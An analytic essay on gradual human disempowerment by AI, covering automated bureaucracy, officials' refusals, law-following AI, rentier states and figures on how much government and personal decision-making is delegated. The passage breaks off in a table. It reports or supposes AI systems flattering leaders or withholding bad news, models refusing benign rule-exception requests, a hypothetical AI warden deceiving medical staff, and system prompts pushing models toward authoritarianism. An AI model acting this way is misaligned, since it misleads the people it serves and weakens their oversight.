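In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go no faster than organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to involve controlling AI by specifying what it should do and supervising it.

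The argument describes a gradual process, so slow adoption does not by itself count against it. The argument would still apply if organisations took 40 years to replace most human work, and the extra time would help only if people used it. The prediction about human work is more damaging to the argument, because it implies that institutions would go on needing people.

Whether that kind of need preserves any influence depends on the jobs people do. A caseworker who confirms 400 proposals a day is employed to control an AI system, but she may have little effect on its decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how individuals use chatbots, raises the similar possibility that teams of people and AI could outcompete human-only teams even if their output consistently departed from the human-only teams' values. The economy would then still employ people while serving their values less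 well. The paper treats deference to AI as a problem only when it distorts a person's beliefs or leads her to judgements that aren't really her own.

AI systems have become much more capable since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. This is weaker evidence against their view than against the view that capabilities would stall, because their case rests on how slowly organisations change.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might not correct one another

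People often use one part of society to repair another. Voters elect a government that restrains a polluting industry, or newspapers expose a corrupt ministry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such repairs could fail because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture affects how people vote and spend. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. If they succeed, the law favours further replacement and the public comes to see it as sensible. Their profits then grow, and they can spend more on influence.

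The same connections can also help correct problems, as they do when voters restrain an industry. Davidson makes this point about culture in the notes where he questions the economic claim. He argues that even if AI produces most films, articles and conversation, producers must make what people want as long as people have the money. He also expects that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

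This treats people's wants as fixed, although culture does much to shape them. A company that makes most of what children watch influences what they will want as adults. Learning from other people's mistakes can also be slow. Smokers were visibly dying of lung cancer for decades before smoking became unusual in rich countries. Still, it did become unusual, despite the tobacco industry's efforts and large advertising budget.

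Kulveit and colleagues need to show that harmful influence spreads among the three systems more easily than correction does, not just that the systems influence one another. They have a reason to expect this, since replacing workers gives companies money to spend on influence and takes money away from the people who might object. Nobody has measured how strong the effect is, and critics can fairly ask why systems that start out serving people wouldn't help one another continue to do so.

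### Whether loyal AI systems would warn people

If AI systems are loyal and truthful, they could tell their users what is happening. Davidson thinks this makes it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would each have a superhumanly capable adviser, and would want to know if the present course led to disaster.

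These leaders might still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. But they would face the choice repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement, which can make cooperation stable. Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

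The kind of danger depends on whether AI systems serve an institution or the person who leads it. A ministry's AI might faithfully serve the ministry, with its budget and procedures, and leave the minister to sign what it produces. If it served the minister personally, she could gain far more power than the constitution allows.

Leaders already ignore good advice, and some choose advisers who flatter them. A leader who doesn't want bad news could pick an AI that withholds it, and in a sense that AI would be following her wishes. Others might understand a warning and carry on anyway. For example, a ruler could accept a bargain that keeps him rich and powerful for life and leaves his affairs to AI after he dies.

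Davidson has also tried to make the best case for the opposite view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who object to this use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Those who take part adopt beliefs that justify it. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still less convincing than the danger of power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

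Critics and defenders of the argument also disagree about what it costs to keep an AI system loyal. Critics tend to expect a one-time cost, while defenders tend to expect a permanent one, partly because every new system needs checking again. Suppose two companies of equal size each grow by 10% a year. If one of them stops growing for a year to make sure that its AI serves its owners, it ends up about 9% smaller than its rival and stays that way. But if it has to keep paying for checks that its rival skips, and its size relative to the rival shrinks by 3% every year, it is 22% of the rival's size after 50 years and less than 5% after 100. If the defenders are right, a technical solution to alignment wouldn't be enough, because the organisations that used it would lose ground to those that didn't.

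### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding towards disaster with little serious opposition. He calls their scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He says they include feedback in which each loss makes the next more likely, but leave out negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that limits it.

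Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may protect workers from sudden job losses better than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts that any loss of power would be global.

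The criticism about feedback is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but on Jedlička's reading they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolt. But his historical examples are less reassuring than they seem. The Luddites failed to stop the looms, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters did win limits on AI, but they did so by refusing to work for studios that needed scripts. A strike depends on implicit control, so it becomes less effective as AI learns to do the strikers' jobs.

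This makes the timing of resistance important. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists. People who resisted that early would do so while employers and states still needed them. This is the most hopeful part of his argument, but nobody can yet say whether it is correct.

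Defenders cite the British crown to show that formal power can outlast real power, but the example also fits Jedlička's view quite well, because kings lost their power through conflict. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before their successors accepted a smaller role. If human rulers lost their position to AI in the same way, there would probably be open conflict that people would notice.

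Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, that suppressing a revolt can entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt came. He shows that there are more possible paths than the scenarios suggest, but he does not estimate how likely each one is.

### Whether the loss would be permanent, and how bad it would be

A loss of power becomes irreversible when the people who would have to undo it no longer can. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way this might happen. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of less visible structural risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make the habit worse. Institutions move money and staff to the latest emergency, and the specialists who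 could prevent the next one leave or are too busy. Once expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to spend. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values people held when they set the systems up.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as registers for contesting decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures come from a single-author workshop paper that models an imagined society after human-level AI arrives, so they are weak evidence about actual dates. The loss of specialists is believable without the simulation, because the benefits agency with 400 caseworkers reached the same position by not replacing people who left.

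Davidson, by contrast, thinks the slow pace helps, because a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study the problem as it develops and use AI to help solve it. He thinks most of the work can wait until then. This assumes that people will notice the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small reductions in human control may go undetected until people have given up their authority. Davidson's view also assumes that people will still have the skills to respond, which Sahoo doubts.

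Even a permanent loss of power would not necessarily be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours, in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned, more competent systems could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people often are. 80,000 Hours worries that people would hand over control unintentionally and in a way few of them would endorse, for instance to systems with no conscious experience.

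Evidence can't fully settle this disagreement, because it is partly about values. Someone who cares only about welfare could welcome a well-run society in which people decide nothing important, but someone who values self-government for its own sake would consider it a serious loss. Estimates of the danger vary accordingly. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, while 80,000 Hours says only that the chance is very uncertain.

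### What the loss of oversight requires

People can lose oversight of their institutions under much weaker conditions. Two of the empirical claims have to hold in a modest form: organisations must replace a good deal of human work with AI, and they must become worse at noticing and correcting mistakes as a result. The AI only has to be cheap enough, and right often enough, that managers stop paying people to do the work, even if people are still better at some of it.

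The weaker worry doesn't depend on why democracy arose, who owns the AI systems or how AI affects culture. It doesn't require harm to spread from one system to another, although that would make matters worse. The loss doesn't have to be permanent either. A shortage of trained staff that takes ten years to fix could cause thousands of people to lose their homes without threatening humanity's survival.

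Several of the objections are much weaker in this case. Davidson may be right that a few owners and officials would keep their power, but that does not help a woman who has wrongly received a demand for 960 euros. Those officials may not know which letters are wrong either. Even if adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that is long enough for a generation of experienced caseworkers to retire.

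The objections about warnings and resistance still matter. An AI system could help caseworkers find errors they would have missed, and public anger could force an agency to hire more caseworkers. But a complaint can only fix a wrong payment if it reaches someone who can still work out the correct amount and has the authority to change it.

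## How human officials limit what a state can do

Suppose a benefits agency replaces its caseworkers with software that makes exactly as many mistakes as they did. An audit of error rates would find no difference, but it would not measure what the caseworkers did besides calculate payments. They could make an exception in an unusual case, refuse an order they thought illegal, tell a journalist about it, or answer for their conduct in court. The government also had to keep them willing to come to work.

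### Where discretion goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees, such as police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in giving out benefits or penalties. Laws never foresee every case, so these employees work out what a law means in practice. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy.

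*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies gradually handed officials' decisions to computers. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began to enter their own data, and the remaining staff mostly designed systems, maintained them or ran the help desk. In this system-level bureaucracy, an official looks at an individual case only if somebody complains.

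Traffic fines changed in a similar way. A Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let her off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce her fine if she showed that a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras and computers took over most of this work and charged everyone a fixed amount. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine, because the new law made no allowance for it. A fine could therefore follow the law exactly and still be unfair. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a new kind of arbitrariness, caused by rigidity instead of favouritism.

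The old system, in which officials decided individual cases, was often worse. Officials might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Research cited by Bovens and Zouridis found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that software can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

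Some discretion also passes to the people who turn the law into code. The designers of the student grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects every case rather than just one caseworker's, but a single court ruling can then correct them all.

Dutch ministers and members of parliament approved the rule changes and the spending on computers. But according to Bovens and Zouridis, no one ever explicitly debated whether the whole transformation was desirable. The transformation was a large decision made through small ones, like those Kahn described.

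Language models could bring back some flexibility, because they can read a driver's letter about a missing sign, but it is less clear whether they would use it well. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A model with legal authority to grant exceptions might behave differently from one asked to help someone evade a rule.

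### The arithmetic of refusal

In a dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Commentators in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president was immune from prosecution.

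The more officials an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. If an order needs 1,000 officials and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the probability of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If software reduces the number of officials needed to ten, that probability falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, even though each official is as willing to refuse as before.

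Officials often don't decide independently, because they have had the same training, fear the same punishment and watch what their colleagues do. In the extreme case, all 1,000 follow one commander, so they all refuse 1% of the time and all obey otherwise. Each official still has a 1% chance of refusing, but the chance that at least one refuses is also 1%, compared with 99.996% if they decided independently. A ruler can also remove likely refusers before giving the order.

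The calculation also leaves out whether refusals stop the order. On average, ten of the 1,000 independent officials refuse, and the government may replace them. If it takes 100 refusals to stop the order, independent officials will practically never stop it. Mass refusal happens when people influence one another, so the connections that make a first refusal less likely can also help refusal spread to enough officials to stop the order.

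Past cases suggest that a few refusals are unlikely to stop a state's abuses. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion of nearly 500 men that received orders to murder the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward at first, and the battalion went on to murder about 1,500 people. Ordinary staff can also help less extreme illegality continue, as they did for years in Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefits.

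One person may be enough to leak a secret. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst, copied a secret American history of the Vietnam War that he had worked on and gave it to newspapers, which began to publish it in 1971. The 99.996% figure is therefore a better rough guide to the risk of a leak than to the chance of stopping an order. A government that needs only ten people for an illegal operation has far fewer potential leakers.

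*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. Such a leader now needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. Workers outside government could also resist and make the coup less profitable. If AI agents did these people's work and obeyed every instruction, the leader would need far fewer accomplices.

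*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related concern that other models will match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, so that a smaller group with less expertise could disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment. This is a forecast, and disrupting a government is much easier than running a country afterwards. Defenders would also have better tools.

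### Software that refuses

Developers could also build the refusal into the software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve a person or organisation but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", loyal agents without that limit. Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read and reason about laws as written. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to bar agents from certain government roles unless they can be shown to follow the law rigorously.

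If this worked, it could be a great improvement on human officials. The officials in the example refuse an unlawful order 1% of the time, whereas all 1,000 copies of a model that always recognised and refused such orders would refuse. Nobody could pressure the model by threatening its career or family, because it would have neither.

Copies of one AI model do not judge orders independently, as different officials can. Anthropic tells its Claude models to treat their responses as more like policies than individual choices, because many people may send the same message. If the policy is wrong, nearly every copy may make the same mistake. An official can also reword a request that a model has refused and try again, whereas a person who has refused once will remember it and may warn her colleagues.

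If one AI model refuses an official's request, he can try others. *PowerBench* (2026) includes a request from the head of a national records commission, who wants a strategy for taking over a citizens' assembly's authority to settle disputed facts. Of 24 models, 18 refused. With human staff, he might need most of his department to cooperate, but here he needs only one of the six models that did not refuse. The request was only for advice, which might be legal to follow, so the result does not show how often models would carry out illegal orders.

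Whoever deploys a model can also change its behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give it. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian tendencies. A simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them promote authoritarianism more. The models gave far fewer authoritarian answers in realistic tasks than in psychological questionnaires, so relying on the questionnaires alone would overstate the danger.

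Some developers try to prevent customers from overriding certain refusals. Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute" control over society, the military or the economy, whatever its instructions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude's refusals to those of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse even Anthropic in such cases. The absolute rule covers only extreme cases, so Claude would have to use its own judgement about an order to send 10,000 doubtful repayment demands.

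Even a model that tries to obey the law may not recognise a breach. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers did not design existing laws for billions of small decisions by AI agents, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. If one agent selects names, another drafts letters and a third stops payments, each may see only a lawful step. Human officials have the same problem when a ministry divides up the work, but they can discuss it with each other informally.

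Following the law also conflicts somewhat with using discretion. A model trained to apply rules strictly may refuse a minister's illegal order, but it may also deny a claimant an exception they deserve. To handle both situations correctly, it has to identify when the law allows an exception, and judges disagree about some of those cases.

All this suggests that software could refuse orders, perhaps better than people do, but only if the person giving the orders cannot also choose, reconfigure or replace the model. A court or parliament would need the power to stop that person from doing so, and people would have to enforce its decisions.

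### Someone to question and punish

After a scandal, a parliamentary committee can question a caseworker about who told her to send the letters, and her answer may contradict the minister's. Software that records every instruction and decision could supply much of this evidence, and a complete log may be more reliable than her memory. But the log helps only if outsiders can read it and the minister cannot delete it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without help from more AI.

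Human officials can also be imprisoned or sued for breaking the law, and a log of an AI agent's actions doesn't replace that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will permanently damage his eyesight unless he takes medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. Under American federal law, the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, he can't sue it because it isn't legally a person. He can't sue the medical staff either, because the agent deceived them, and in this example the state itself is immune.

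A legislature could close that gap by making the state pay for harm its AI systems cause. The prisoner would then receive money, but the AI warden would still face no personal penalty. A human warden may decide not to interfere with the medicine because he fears a criminal conviction. Fear of personal liability is an unreliable restraint, since immunity rules and employers often protect officials from paying damages. It can also keep honest employees silent. A law could make a senior official personally liable for the AI warden's conduct, but only one person would then be liable where several used to be.

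### Willing staff and taxpayers

People have implicit control over the government because it needs their work. Replacing officials and soldiers with software would weaken that control, even if the software could apply the law, grant exceptions and keep honest records.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers needed money and men for war, so they had to bargain with their subjects, who gained rights and some say in government in return. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly and on the political scientist Margaret Levi's point that governments depend on most people paying their taxes without constant force. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their authoritarian governments invested in education.

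Security forces provide another check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can't badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Autonomous weapons lack the family ties that can make soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance might also let a government break up a protest before it grew large enough for soldiers or police to have to decide whether to obey orders.

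Suppose workers' taxes supply 80 of every 100 euros in a government's budget. A strike that stops a quarter of those payments costs the government 20 euros. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and workers only 8 euros, the same strike costs it 2. The government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them.

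Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. *The Rentier State* (1987), by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, examines governments that receive much of their income from abroad, mainly by selling oil, and so have less need to tax their citizens. Such governments can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

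Other researchers dispute that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken over the profits from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a new source of income. But even the richest oil states need people to staff their offices, police forces and armies, so they can't show what would happen to a state that needed hardly anyone.

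## How much has been delegated so far

Published figures on AI adoption often mix up three things. The first is use, such as when a caseworker asks a chatbot to reword a letter. The second is delegation of decisions, where the system decides, or effectively decides, something like whether a woman keeps her housing benefit. The third is loss of the ability to correct, which happens when the agency can no longer tell that a decision is wrong or work out the right one. An agency can use AI heavily without delegating any decisions, or delegate thousands and still have enough trained staff to take them back.

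There are many figures for use, a few for delegated decisions, and very little on whether anyone could still correct the results.

### Counting uses

US federal agencies must report their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget each year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that this is 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Government Executive reports 105% growth since 2024 because it uses a lower count for that year.

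Each entry is a "use case", one application of AI for one purpose, and many aren't running. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet been deployed. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the total, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That leaves roughly a third in operation. Some of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase, but its spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much.

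The list also excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list each use of ordinary commercial software unless the use is high-impact. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The list may therefore have no separate entry for a chatbot with 10,000 users, even though it includes abandoned pilots.

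Surveys of companies also mostly measure use. In responses to the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The 40% figure is closer to a measure of delegation because agents can act, but it doesn't distinguish firms that let agents book meetings from firms that let them approve loans.

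### Counting decisions in government

The American inventory's "high-impact" category, for systems that serve as "the principal basis" of an agency's decision or action, is the closest it comes to counting decisions. Agencies put 445 uses (12.3% of the total) in this category, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Even these uses are mixed, and include both software that summarises patients' clinical data and a voice bot for call centres.

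The 2024 test was broader, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under the new test, agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they weren't. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency explained that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis for Brookings, told FedScoop she considers the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, would rather ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to establish.

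Her version would cover the caseworker who confirms 400 proposals a day. Under the current wording, an agency could argue that the caseworker's own judgement is the principal basis of each decision, even if she never rejects a proposal.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a national target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, which gives them a personal reason to delegate quickly. The announcement doesn't define what counts as moving a service to agentic AI. Gulf News' later *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* describes the goal in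 softer terms, as moving half of operations to models "supported by" agentic AI. A service in which an agent drafts and an official decides could meet that description.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explains where the 50% target came from in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. He says officials reviewed all government services and judged that about 70% could tolerate some AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. This process is more careful than the target suggests, but it still approves services one at a time and doesn't show whether those that passed could all fail together. Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and both people and AI systems audit the logs.

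The first federal AI agents work on procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Individual emirates report faster progress. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that Abu Dhabi's services platform processes 95% of requests using AI and renews certain licences before anyone asks. Processing a request "using AI" could mean anything from sorting it to granting it. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous" ones in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on a common framework for reconciling payments, so the authority may have delegated work closer to bookkeeping than to judgement.

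Albania has a software cabinet "minister" called Diella, which runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Its job is to tackle corruption, and it delivered an inaugural address to parliament in 2025. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* quotes Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, who told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Diella is "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". He also complained that nobody outside knows what data it relies on or who maintains it. If he is right, Albania has delegated hardly any decisions to Diella, despite its title.

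### Targets in war and research at Anthropic

Maven is an American military system, built mainly by Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals to identify objects on a battlefield and suggest ways to strike them. Savage Minds cites a Wired report in which an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that targeting output rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran.

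This figure comes second-hand from one official. It counts the targets Maven produces, not the targets that forces attacked or that a person examined and rejected. On the scale of delegation, Maven proposes targets and people confirm them. Checking 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 70 people on twelve-hour shifts. Savage Minds describes the work as now needing only a handful of operators. If both the number of targets and the number of operators are roughly right, the operators can't be spending long on most of the targets.

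In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Of all the figures here, this is the closest to a direct measure of the share of work delegated over time. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. If the models applied the term "leads" too broadly, the result would be inflated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing how capable Claude is, and its researchers probably hand work to AI sooner than most people do.

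### What people hand over to a chatbot

The best evidence on individuals is *Who's in Charge?*, a paper from January 2026. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original argument for gradual disempowerment. The paper analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

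A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Occasionally asking whether to send a message now is a mild case of handing over actions, and outsourcing many decisions in different parts of life is a severe one. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. They seem to have sent Claude's words almost unchanged, and Claude also told them to wait three or four hours before replying.

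A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily, according to the paper. The severe rates for moral judgements and for actions were lower, though each was above 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

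These figures describe what a conversation could lead to. The researchers also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message because "it wasn't me". They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, and none for moral judgements. They treat these rates as minimums because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not tell it.

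The trend comes from a different set of conversations, on which users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, particularly after May. The researchers don't know why. Different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem for developers who train models on users' approval.

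The reliability of the severe rates depends on the classifier, Opus 4.5. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, so the 0.076% is less certain than it looks. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The data come from single conversations with one company's product, so they can't show whether a particular person became more dependent over several months.

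The paper shows some people delegating personal decisions. It doesn't study lost skills, which it counts as disempowering only if people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't count if you have GPS.

### Whether people could still correct the results

None of these figures shows how often staff reverse a system's decision, or whether they could do the work without it. The American inventory gives only the number of systems for benefits and policing, not how many people each one affects. The Social Security Administration lists 17 uses that support services and benefits processing, and the Department of Justice lists 170 for law enforcement. The inventory doesn't give a number for defence or intelligence.

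There are some indirect signs of how well agencies can oversee their AI systems. Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. The safeguards may still exist. Veterans Affairs had described its precautions in more detail the year before, and Friedler thought it might still be taking them, but she was much less confident that it was. Among deployed systems whose origin was disclosed, 72% involved contractors, so an agency that finds a fault may need a supplier to fix it. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

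The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and buys supplies for other federal agencies, has published figures on automation and, according to Savage Minds, cut nearly 40% of its staff after October 2024. The agency wants to free up a million hours now spent on manual, low-value tasks. Savage Minds describes this as an annual goal, but according to MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook*, it covers fiscal years 2026 and 2027 together.

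By June 2026 GSA had apparently almost reached it. In Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026), deputy administrator Michael Lynch credited automation with saving about 400,000 hours. Another 500,000 came from employees' suggestions for tasks to drop or simplify, so more than half of the claimed saving isn't delegation. Some of the automation isn't recent AI either. ExecutiveGov reports that GSA has introduced more than 190 automated applications since 2019. Regular use of AI did spread quickly, from about 15% of staff in early 2025 to about 70%.

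A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a million hours over two years equals the work of 250 people. GSA had more than 10,000 employees before the cuts and lost several thousand. Even if every saved hour is real, the programme replaced only a small part of the lost labour.

Lynch told an audience in April that having fewer staff had not slowed GSA down (Washington Technology, 2026, *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*). By August, GSA wanted to "meaningfully increase" hiring, and current and former officials said its buildings division needed a significant number of new people to recover from the cuts (Heckman, 2026, *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*).

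GSA's case differs from that of the imagined benefits agency, which stopped replacing caseworkers because its systems worked so well. GSA lost its people mainly through a political decision to shrink the government, and turned to automation partly to handle the work they left behind. It noticed the shortage within about two years and began trying to fix it, which is some evidence against the idea that such losses go unnoticed. But the officials were talking about a shortage of staff to run buildings, which is easier to notice than a mistake that nobody left in the office knows how to find.

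## How well people oversee automated systems

An agency can keep its caseworkers and still miss its automated system's mistakes. If the system matches a woman on housing benefit with another person's tax record, a caseworker has to notice the error. Human review is often the main safeguard for AI agents too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

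### The arithmetic of review

An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. A caseworker who confirms 400 proposals without a break has 72 seconds for each. With 4,000 proposals she has 7.2 seconds, enough to read the name and the amount. Suppose that 1% of proposals are wrong, and that she catches either 90% or 40% of the errors. (All three rates are assumptions.)

| | 400 cases a day | 4,000 cases a day |
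|---|---|---|
| Time for each case | 72 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| Wrong proposals | 4 | 40 |
| Errors missed if she catches 90% | 0.4 | 4 |
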